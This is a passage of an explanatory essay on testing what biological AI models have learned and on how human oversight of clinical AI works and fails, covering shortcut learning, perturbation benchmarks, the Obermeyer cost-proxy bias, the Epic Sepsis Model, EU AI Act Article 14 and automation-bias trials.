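When a model's internal activity matches a label, the activity contains that information, but the model's predictions may not depend on it. The review *From conservation scores to language models* (2026) gives a similar warning about attention weights, which measure how strongly a model connects different parts of a sequence. These weights often link amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, but that doesn't prove the model relies on structure. To test whether a model relies on a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes as expected.

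Simon and Zou tested features of ESM-2 on collagen, in which every third amino acid is glycine. They chose three features that are active on this repeating pattern and gave the model a short sequence with one visible glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later. When they strengthened the features at the visible glycine only, the model also gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Strengthening features that simply mark glycine changed the predictions only at the position where they were strengthened. This is good evidence that the first set of features can cause the model to continue the repeating pattern.

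Strengthening a feature can also push a model into a state that never occurs naturally. A useful further test would be to switch the features off in real collagen sequences. If the model relies on them, this should worsen its predictions of the next glycine more than switching off other features of similar strength would. Complex biology is harder to test this way. Goodfire describes its own attempts to steer Evo 2 as early-stage.

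### Shortcuts and data leakage

Even a feature the model uses may have little to do with the biology. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About a third of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from the other. The network's AUC was 0.93 on new images from the same two systems, but only 0.82 on images from a third. The researchers also found that a network could identify an image's hospital system more than 99.9 percent of the time.

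A model can score well at detecting pneumonia just by identifying the hospital an image came from. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 images, and pneumonia appears in 340 from the first and 10 from the second. A program that ranks every image from the first hospital above every image from the second has an AUC of about 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing, without using any information about the lungs. The type of scanner can provide a similar shortcut. Staff often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, so a model can predict illness by recognising the machine.

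A model may predict disease from an image by recognising which scanner took it. A heat map may reveal this shortcut if it highlights a label in the corner of the image, but not if the difference between scanners is spread across the whole image. Testing the model at a hospital that supplied none of the training data is more reliable, provided that hospital doesn't have the same link between scanner and disease.

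Data leakage is a different problem, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training and makes it look better at handling new cases than it is. Biological data are especially prone to this because related organisms have similar genes. If researchers divide sequences at random, near-copies can end up in both the training set and the test set. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this by grouping similar sequences and keeping each group within a single set.

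Leakage can also come through another model. *Paraplume*, which predicts the part of an antibody that binds its target, leaves out one protein language model because that model was trained on AlphaFold's predictions, and some of the structures AlphaFold used overlapped with Paraplume's test set. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (2026) raises the same concern about models of whole cells. A cell line may be absent from a model's final training data but present in the huge collection it was first trained on, so the review asks developers to keep a full record of that collection.

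### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Biologists learn about genes partly by perturbing them (switching them off or making them more active) and measuring how other genes respond. A model that could predict the results would save many experiments. It might also have learned something about how genes affect each other, and developers of large cell models hoped their models would learn this from training on data from millions of cells.

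In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (*Nature Methods*, 2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven deep learning models, five of them foundation models pretrained on large collections of cells, with deliberately simple rules. One dataset recorded the effects of activating 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the other 62 pairs.

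For a pair of genes A and B, the simplest serious competitor just adds their separate effects:

ŷ_AB = y_A + y_B − y_control

Each y is the activity of another gene on a logarithmic scale. If that activity is normally 5, but rises to 6 when A is activated and 6.5 when B is activated, the rule predicts 7.5 when both are activated. All seven models had larger errors than this rule.

The rule assumes that genes never interact, so it can't predict when a pair's effect will differ from the sum of the two genes' separate effects. The full dataset contained 5,035 such cases, but none of the models was better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change. The models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and were seldom right when they did.

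In a further test on single-gene perturbations that were not in the training data, none of the models consistently beat a simple linear model or the average response in the training data. A linear model trained on perturbations in another cell line did best. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had asked the original developers to check their code, which makes it less likely that the team ran the models badly. But the team used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

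A later paper, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, argues that the negative results come largely from poor metrics. The choice of metric certainly matters. In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) found correlations above 0.95 between predicted and measured gene activity in most datasets. Perturbations that barely changed the cells were the easiest to predict on this measure, so a high score can reflect how little effect the perturbation had. But better scoring doesn't always favour complex models. When models were evaluated with *Systema*, a framework designed to look beyond the changes that many perturbations share, simple averages again performed about as well as established models across ten datasets.

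Larger datasets have produced better results. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) compared more than 600 models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. They too found little benefit from foundation models on the leukaemia data, but some did much better than simple baselines on a dataset with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines. In one cell line, the best model closed 77 percent of the gap between predicting the average and the limit set by experimental error. The researchers work for GenBio AI, which develops such models, but most of the top performers weren't its own cell models.

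The ten best sources of information in this comparison all drew on existing knowledge, such as databases of which proteins interact. The prediction method simply averaged the responses to the most similar genes in the training data. These results show that a model can use existing biological knowledge to predict the outcomes of new experiments, but they are much weaker evidence that a model has learned the mechanisms independently.

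*Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. Across nine datasets, simple rules nearly solved about 40 percent of the cases but did poorly on about 30 percent. Deep models did better on these harder cases, an advantage that disappears from view when results are averaged over all cases. They predicted which genes would respond and in which direction, but not by how much.

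The original finding is therefore too broad to apply to deep learning as a whole, but the problem isn't solved. Li and colleagues compared 13 methods on 25 datasets and found none that worked consistently on new cell types. In *The Delta Gap* (November 2026), a simple linear model still beat every deep variant tested on one widely used dataset. Those variants predicted the direction of change correctly only 52 to 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

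Researchers can at least estimate which predictions to trust. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, measure how far a predicted response lies from the nearest response in the training data. The absolute correlation between this distance and the prediction's accuracy averaged 0.81, so a laboratory could use the distance to decide which predictions to check first. The correlation also suggests that the model is most accurate when a response resembles one in its training data, and a model could achieve that accuracy without representing the mechanism.

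### Sullivan on understanding

The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists' understanding is usually limited by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, which she calls "link uncertainty", and not by the model's opacity. She disagrees with the view that simple models give scientists more understanding than complex ones because people can see how their parts produce the result. On that view, an opaque network might explain nothing about a cell even if it predicted everything about it.

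One of Sullivan's examples is a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, summarises Sullivan's view as being that, without such evidence, a model offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, which describes a way the result might come about but not necessarily the actual one. Jensen prefers to treat machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without representing their causes. Tide tables compiled from past records, with no theory of gravity, are an everyday example.

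Sullivan is right that seeing inside a model isn't enough. Anyone could see the prophage feature, but researchers needed experiments with scrambled DNA and 80 other genomes to find out how far its name could be trusted. The X-ray network also shows why the link between a model and the phenomenon matters, because its predictions depended on the hospital as well as the disease.

Her account is less helpful when biologists don't yet know which link to test. An opaque model might correctly predict that switching off one gene activates another without showing which of a dozen proteins carries the signal. Looking inside the model may suggest a candidate, but only an experiment on cells or molecules can show whether that protein carries the signal.

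### From a feature to an experiment

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) propose using autoencoder features to generate hypotheses. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* gives an example with nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The features in that study recovered known causes of heat resistance and also pointed to amino acids that nobody had linked to it.

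Many such leads will fail. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 possible prophages that genome models had flagged outside the known ones, and judged only 22 likely to be real. A proposed mechanism therefore needs a test that could show it is wrong.

Simon and Zou found a model feature that is active in bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one well-studied enzyme, it is active beside the places that bind a magnesium ion and UDP-GlcNAc, the molecule that supplies the sugar. The feature is also active in related enzymes with no labelled binding sites. They suggest that these enzymes have binding sites in the same places, but say this still needs validation.

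Suppose the feature is active at position 94 of one of these unlabelled enzymes, and position 93 is an aspartate, an amino acid whose negative charge could hold a magnesium ion. The hypothesis is that aspartate 93 holds the magnesium the enzyme needs to bind UDP-GlcNAc.

Some checks need no laboratory. The biologists should align the sequence with those of well-studied relatives. If this comparison already points to position 93, the autoencoder has added little, even if the hypothesis is true. They can also test whether ESM-2 uses the feature by switching it off and seeing whether the model's predictions near that position get worse.

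Existing deep mutational scans, in which researchers make thousands of versions of a protein and measure how well each one works, may also help test the hypothesis. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) found that mutations which silenced biologically labelled features at more positions tended to do more damage in these scans. If a scan of a closely related protein shows that changing the matching aspartate does no harm, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

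For the decisive test, the biologists make the normal enzyme and two altered versions. One has alanine, a small uncharged amino acid, in place of aspartate 93. The other has the same change at a different aspartate, which is equally common among related enzymes but which the feature does not respond to. The biologists check that each version folds properly, then measure how well it binds magnesium and UDP-GlcNAc and how fast it transfers the sugar. They write down beforehand what each result would mean.

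| Result for the enzyme without aspartate 93 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| It folds properly and binds magnesium and UDP-GlcNAc normally | The proposed mechanism is wrong |
| It folds badly and doesn't work | The test is inconclusive, because the damaged shape could explain the failure |
| It folds properly but binds poorly, and so does the other altered version | The feature has little claim to have picked out the binding site |
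| It folds properly but binds poorly, while the other altered version works | The result supports the mechanism, and a measured structure could show whether the magnesium is where the hypothesis puts it |

The folding check and the second altered enzyme are meant to rule out other explanations. Adam's growth tests on the yeast gene YIL033C had no such check, so they couldn't rule out the kinase.

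If the enzyme binds normally without aspartate 93, the biologists should reject the proposed mechanism, but ESM-2 may still be good at predicting which amino acid belongs at that position. Evolution could have preserved the aspartate for another reason, such as keeping the enzyme stable in heat, and the model would have learned the same pattern.

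## What human oversight requires

The time available for human oversight varies widely. A biologist who doubts a model's hypothesis about an enzyme can spend months testing it, while a doctor who doubts a model's recommendation may have less than a minute to assess it. A hospital committee that meets four times a year to decide which software the doctors may use is also exercising oversight.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight has to be deliberate. A nurse who happens to notice an unusual dose may save a patient, but a hospital can't rely on that unless it has assigned and trained someone to check doses.

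### Approval, monitoring and institutional control

At level A2 on the scale Liu and Liu propose, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. For example, an order to stop a kidney patient's drug takes effect only if a doctor agrees. Engineers call this a "human in the loop".

At A3, where the software orders repeat blood tests by itself, a pharmacist might review the orders every evening, cancel any that make no sense and switch the function off if something is going wrong. This is monitoring with the power to intervene, or a "human on the loop". *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes the tool as acting without prior review, while staff check selected actions soon afterwards and handle any cases it refers to them.

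Institutional control is slower but covers far more patients. A hospital committee decides whether to use the software, which blood results it may act on and when to withdraw it. A research ethics committee decides whether a study involving patients may go ahead, and a regulator decides whether a company may sell the product.

| Kind of oversight | Who does it | When | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
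| Approval before action | The doctor or scientist handling the case | Before each output takes effect | Errors that look normal in a single case, and cases in which the system stays silent |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Staff who watch the system at work | During use or soon afterwards | Harm that happens faster than anyone can react |
| Institutional control | Hospital committees, research ethics committees and regulators | Before launch and at later reviews | Problems that nobody measures or reports |

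Researchers disagree about whether oversight includes monitoring a system's overall performance. Sterz and colleagues treat this monitoring as a separate duty that the same person may also have, while Gaube and colleagues count it as oversight. In Gaube and colleagues' example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, a radiologist corrects the tool's report on one patient, a senior radiologist audits many such decisions, and a safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance. A compliance officer can also order the developer to retrain the tool.

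The wider definition is more useful because a doctor who checks individual outputs (case-level review) can't see everything revealed by tracking error rates across thousands of them (system-level monitoring). But the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight apply to both.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can do this reliably only under four conditions:

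- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or at least its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see that a risk exists and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and gives proper weight to the interests of the people affected.

Suppose a hospital doctor has two hours a day to approve 300 outputs, including draft replies to patients, repeat prescriptions and test orders. That gives her 24 seconds for each.

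The reviewer has causal power, since nothing goes out without her approval and the reject button works. But if she has to spend five minutes writing a replacement for every order she rejects, ten rejections leave her about 14 seconds for each of the other 290 outputs. Sterz and colleagues distinguish an unattractive option like rejecting an order from a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that isn't connected to anything. She would lose her power over some of the orders if the software released them automatically after a fixed time.

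Her epistemic access is much worse. In 24 seconds, she can notice a dose that is ten times too high, but she doesn't have time to open the patient's record and discover that his kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription. She has the medical training to understand what that would mean. One remedy that Sterz and colleagues discuss is to show her the output only after she has made up her own mind, so that it can't influence her first judgement, but she has no time for this at 300 cases a day.

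Self-control depends on the job as well as on character. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight fails if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering. By her 250th approval, a doctor may be clicking before she has finished reading. People also tend to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. This habit, known as automation bias, is more likely when the machine is usually right.

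The reviewer probably has fitting intentions when she starts the job, but the hospital can undermine them. If it asks for a written justification whenever she rejects an order but not when she approves one, she has a reason to approve doubtful orders. If it judges her by how quickly she clears the queue, her interest in finishing conflicts with her duty to look for errors.

So the doctor can stop almost anything but knows enough to stop only obvious mistakes. Other clinicians may be in the same position. BMJ Future Health (2026) observes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, although many of those clinicians are already at the limits of their time and attention.

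According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible. If that is right, the doctor isn't to blame for missing the kidney problem, even though her name is on the prescription. She would still be to blame for approving the tenfold dose. The managers who decided on 300 outputs and two hours knew about both numbers and could have changed them, so they meet the conditions better than she does.

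### Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller on biotechnology

More time would solve much of the doctor's problem, but it might not help a biologist who supervises a system that nobody fully understands. Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2025) raised this doubt in *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, after editing a special issue of the journal *New Biotechnology* on AI in the life sciences. They argue that the complexity of large neural networks and generative AI undermines people's ability to understand and make decisions about them, and that complete oversight may no longer be viable in some contexts. They still think well-chosen interventions, in which people and AI work together, can preserve safety and accountability.

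The article is an editorial, so it offers a considered opinion but no new measurements. Its doubt about human oversight is most convincing if oversight means following every step. No one could have followed how GPT-5 arrived at each of the 29,527 protein recipes it tested in Ginkgo's laboratory. But epistemic access requires only enough knowledge to reduce the risk at hand. For example, a safety officer can forbid a dangerous ingredient without knowing why the model proposed it.

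Oversight is harder when people can't recognise the danger in the output itself. Suppose a model proposes a change that makes a bacterium produce more of a drug but also helps it survive outside the laboratory. A biologist who has never seen such a change may have no reason to object. Giving her more time or a better way to stop the work won't help unless someone also runs an experiment to find out what the bacterium can do.

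### When a reviewer reduces the number of errors

The four conditions don't specify how much knowledge or attention is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave this vague on purpose because it varies by setting. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

Suppose a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, an error rate of 2 percent. A reviewer who checks every case catches 60 percent of the errors, correcting 120 and missing 80. She also wrongly overrides 1 percent of the 9,800 correct outputs, which adds 98 errors. Her review reduces the total from 200 errors to 178.

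If she wrongly overrides 1.5 percent of the correct outputs, she adds 147 errors. This brings the total to 227, and the patients would have been better off without her review.

With e for the system's error rate, c for the share of errors the reviewer catches and w for the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides, review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

In this example, the two sides are equal when w is about 1.2 percent. This threshold is low because correct outputs outnumber errors by 49 to 1, so even a careful reviewer has many chances to make a correct output wrong.

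The margin shrinks as the system improves. If a new version is wrong in only 0.5 percent of cases, it makes 50 errors. The same reviewer, with the original 1 percent rate of wrong overrides, corrects 30 of them but adds about 100, so the total rises from 50 to about 120. A hospital that installs better software should therefore check whether its reviewers still help.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* makes a similar point with an imaginary program, DocBot, which diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly while doctors manage 80 percent. If the doctors replace DocBot's answer with their own whenever the two differ, the final diagnosis is always the doctor's and DocBot has no effect. To improve on DocBot, the doctors must be able to tell in which disagreements they are likely to be right. The article reports that where an AI system outperforms people, involving them usually lowers its accuracy.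 It also cites strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, so an ineffective reviewer can make patients trust a system more without making it safer.

A hospital can find out whether review is helping without knowing its system's error rate or how many errors its reviewers catch. The inequality holds exactly when more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. In the first version of the example, 120 of her 218 overrides are right, or 55 percent, compared with 120 of 267, or 45 percent, in the second. To estimate this share, the hospital could ask specialists to re-examine a random sample of overrides without telling them which answer came from the machine.

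Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the 120 errors she corrects are missed cancers and the 147 she adds are unnecessary repeat scans, the review is well worth having. If the corrected errors are unnecessary scans and the added ones are missed cancers, even the first reviewer does harm. The calculation also leaves out the time spent on review. At two minutes a case, checking 10,000 cases takes 333 hours, or about 15 hours for each of the 22 errors the first reviewer removes on balance.

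### The algorithm that used cost to measure need

Even an excellent reviewer can't correct an error that is invisible in individual cases. A well-known example is the bias in an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in *Science* in 2019, and Agyei includes the algorithm among the documented cases of harm from clinical AI.

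The algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest need. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, because spending records are plentiful and sick people usually cost more. But the American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. Because the algorithm used predicted cost as a measure of need, it underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

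Obermeyer's team compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection into the programme, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses. The team estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

One woman with diabetes and heart failure might cost her insurer $12,000 a year, while another with the same conditions costs $7,000 because she can't take time off work to see a specialist. The algorithm gives the second woman a lower score, and her doctor has no obvious reason to object, since her bills really are lower. Only someone who compares many patients of both races can see the pattern. Doctors had a say over patients who fell below the automatic cut-off, but according to the *Science* paper, they corrected only a small part of the bias.

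Ordinary system-level monitoring could also have missed the bias. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a report on its accuracy would have shown no problem. To find the bias, somebody had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. Fixing it required the power to change the algorithm's design, which a doctor at the bedside did not have. When the developer worked with Obermeyer's team and combined predictions of cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84 percent.

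### Outside testing of the Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model had a more basic fault, in that it performed poorly at the task it was trained for. In an outside evaluation published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan found an AUC of only 0.63, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model was also poorly calibrated.

Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays in the study. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. If clinicians had reviewed every alert perfectly, they would have dismissed the 6,128 false alarms and treated all 843 patients with sepsis, but another 1,709 patients with sepsis would still have had no alert. Doctors often recognised the illness in these patients anyway. Such an alarm is meant to help patients with sepsis who have not received antibiotics in time, and the model flagged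 only 183 of them.

A hospital could have learned most of this without risking any patients. In a silent deployment, the tool runs on current patients and the hospital records its outputs without showing them to the staff providing care. After a few months, the hospital can compare the outputs with what happened to the patients. The evaluation came from a single health system, and a model can do better or worse elsewhere, so each hospital has reason to run its own test.

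### Oversight after launch

A model needs monitoring after launch as well as testing before it, because its performance can change even if nobody modifies it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment and coding systems among the causes. It recommends tracking how well the model ranks patients, how accurate its risk estimates are, how it performs for different groups and how often staff override it.

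Few hospitals seem to have clinicians keep overseeing AI systems once they are in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. The reviewers published a six-point checklist covering the stages from design to maintenance.

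The title of Yesil's article goes further than this evidence. A study may fail to mention monitoring that took place, and 12 studies are a small sample. However, the researchers reported doctors' involvement at the earlier stages, so it would be odd if all of them had forgotten to mention it afterwards. Other reviews report similar gaps. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI tools they use, and *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found little mature evidence from systems in routine care.

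*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that a hospital committee name an owner for each system, test high-risk tools on local data and plan how to withdraw them. The tests should cover the model's output, the clinician's response to it and the patient's outcome. After launch, the committee should track accuracy, near misses and the burden of alerts. It should also require new tests after any important update. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* points out that evidence for one version of a model doesn't automatically apply to the next.

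Liu and Liu suggest two documents that would give such a committee specific terms to enforce. One records what the system may do and under what conditions, much as a hospital defines what a nurse or junior doctor may do. The other sets out the local evidence for giving the system that authority and the risks that remain. If the evidence no longer supports the authority, the hospital should reduce or suspend it. For example, a system that had been ordering blood tests on its own might go back to only recommending them.

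Committees can't assume that a regulator has already tested whether an AI device helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed trials that didn't name the product. Even if it missed nine out of ten, the great majority of devices would have reached the market without evidence that they help patients.

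### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale.

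The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues explain in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the provider decides which oversight measures are appropriate. It either builds them into the system or tells the deployer how to carry them out. The deployer, such as a hospital, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

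As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Most of this list matches Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Overriding and stopping the system are forms of causal power, while understanding and interpreting it are forms of epistemic access. Fitting intentions have no direct equivalent because the Act regulates conduct, though its fines give organisations a motive to take oversight seriously. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14 requires people to understand the system's output but doesn't mention its input. The doctor with 300 approvals would need to understand both, because an order can look sensible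 even when it is based on an old blood test.

The Act doesn't say how many outputs one person may review in an hour. A hospital could give the doctor a training course, a reject button and a warning about automation bias, and claim to have complied. The claim would be weak, because the law requires oversight to be effective, which is hard to show at 24 seconds per output. But the limit will remain unclear until technical standards or courts define it. In-Mind calls the Act's approach to oversight "at best, empirically naïve", since it relies on human overseers to reduce risk despite limited evidence that they can.

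Article 14 concerns people who oversee a system in use, and they would have had little chance of noticing that a care-management score measured the wrong thing. Other articles of the law, which deal with the quality of training data and require providers to keep monitoring their products after sale, are better suited to finding such a fault.

These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, European hospitals have to rely mainly on medical device law, data protection law and their own rules.

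Much of biology will remain outside the Act, which exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The European drug industry's federation concluded in a legal analysis, cited in Drug Target Review's *Making sense of AI*, that many tools for early drug discovery therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. The exemption depends on a system's purpose, so a research model loses it if a company sells the model to hospitals for choosing treatments.

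The exemption is reasonable because a wrong prediction about a compound usually wastes a week in the laboratory and harms nobody. It is harder to justify for a system that operates robots or designs organisms, where a mistake can hurt someone before any product exists. Laws on biosafety and workplace safety still apply to such systems, but they generally contain little about who should supervise the software.

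### What research ethics committees can examine

Research on patients usually needs approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States. These committees developed to review experiments on people, such as giving someone a drug or taking a blood sample. A team that trains a model on old hospital records never meets the patients, so the committee has less to examine and sometimes no role at all.

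If the records identify patients, an American institutional review board can ask where the data came from, who will see them and how the team will protect them. It can check whether patients agreed to this use. If they didn't, it can waive consent, provided that the risk to them is minimal and the study couldn't practicably go ahead without the waiver. It can also question the science, because it has to weigh the risks against the knowledge the study is likely to produce. For example, a board member could ask why a model meant to measure patients' need for care predicts the cost of their care.

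If researchers can't readily identify anyone from the records they receive, US federal rules generally don't count the project as research on human subjects, and no ethics board has to review it. European data protection law is stricter about records that carry a code instead of a name, and usually treats them as personal data if the researchers can link them back to patients.

An American board also has little authority over what happens after a study ends. Under federal rules, boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. If a university team had developed the care-management algorithm from identifiable records, the board could have protected the patients in the dataset from a breach of privacy. But the Black patients who later missed out on extra help would mostly have been different people, and the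 board was not supposed to count harm from the algorithm's later use as a risk of the research.

This limit exists because a committee that could block research over what others might one day do with it would have enormous power and little evidence to guide it. Stanford University has tried a separate review for such risks. Before receiving certain grants, researchers must describe how their work could harm society and what they will do about it.

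An ethics committee has much more power when researchers want to test a model in patient care. It can ask how often the model was wrong in a silent deployment, who will watch for errors during the trial and how many cases that person will review each day. It can also refuse approval until the researchers write down which results would make them stop the trial.

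## How well clinicians catch a machine's errors

An ethics committee can't tell from a model's accuracy how many of its errors clinicians will catch. Researchers have to measure that separately, usually by giving clinicians some wrong advice and seeing what they do with it.

### A trial with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians in Pakistan would notice when ChatGPT was wrong (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual references. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive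 the model's recommendations unaltered and half to receive recommendations with serious, deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Participants could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in then graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

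In the preprint, physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1 percent with flawed ones.

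These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If scores in the other three were unaffected, the average loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. With a model that is wrong in one case in 20, the same loss per error would lower the average score by 1.4 points. But physicians who rarely meet an error may check less carefully, so they could lose more points per error.

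Participants were randomly assigned to receive the errors, so the trial is good evidence that the errors caused the loss. It can't show whether the training helped because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, there was no untrained group for comparison. There was also no group without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. In an earlier trial by the same team, 58 trained physicians scored 71 percent with GPT-4o and 43 percent with conventional online resources, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. If the cases in the two trials were about equally hard, which isn't certain, physicians may do better with advice that is wrong half the time than with no AI.

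Unlike a physician reading a written case, a doctor on a ward can examine the patient again or see how the patient responds to treatment, and either might expose a wrong diagnosis. The doctor may also have far less than the 12 minutes per case that these physicians had. Errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own. The study included only 44 physicians, all from one country, so the size of the loss elsewhere is uncertain.

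Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

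This suggests that physicians catch more errors when cues show them where to look. They received all the cues together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The light also wouldn't help with an error that all three models missed.

### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Experience might protect doctors better than a short course does. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating beside each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

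| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct. Experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms. A hospital with an accurate system would rarely see this difference, and might therefore conclude that it could safely put junior staff in charge of checking the system.

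In the experiment, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The results show that radiologists at every level can be swayed, but not how often this would happen in a screening programme.

Some of this deference has little to do with whether the advice comes from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, believing it came from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy well below its level without AI.

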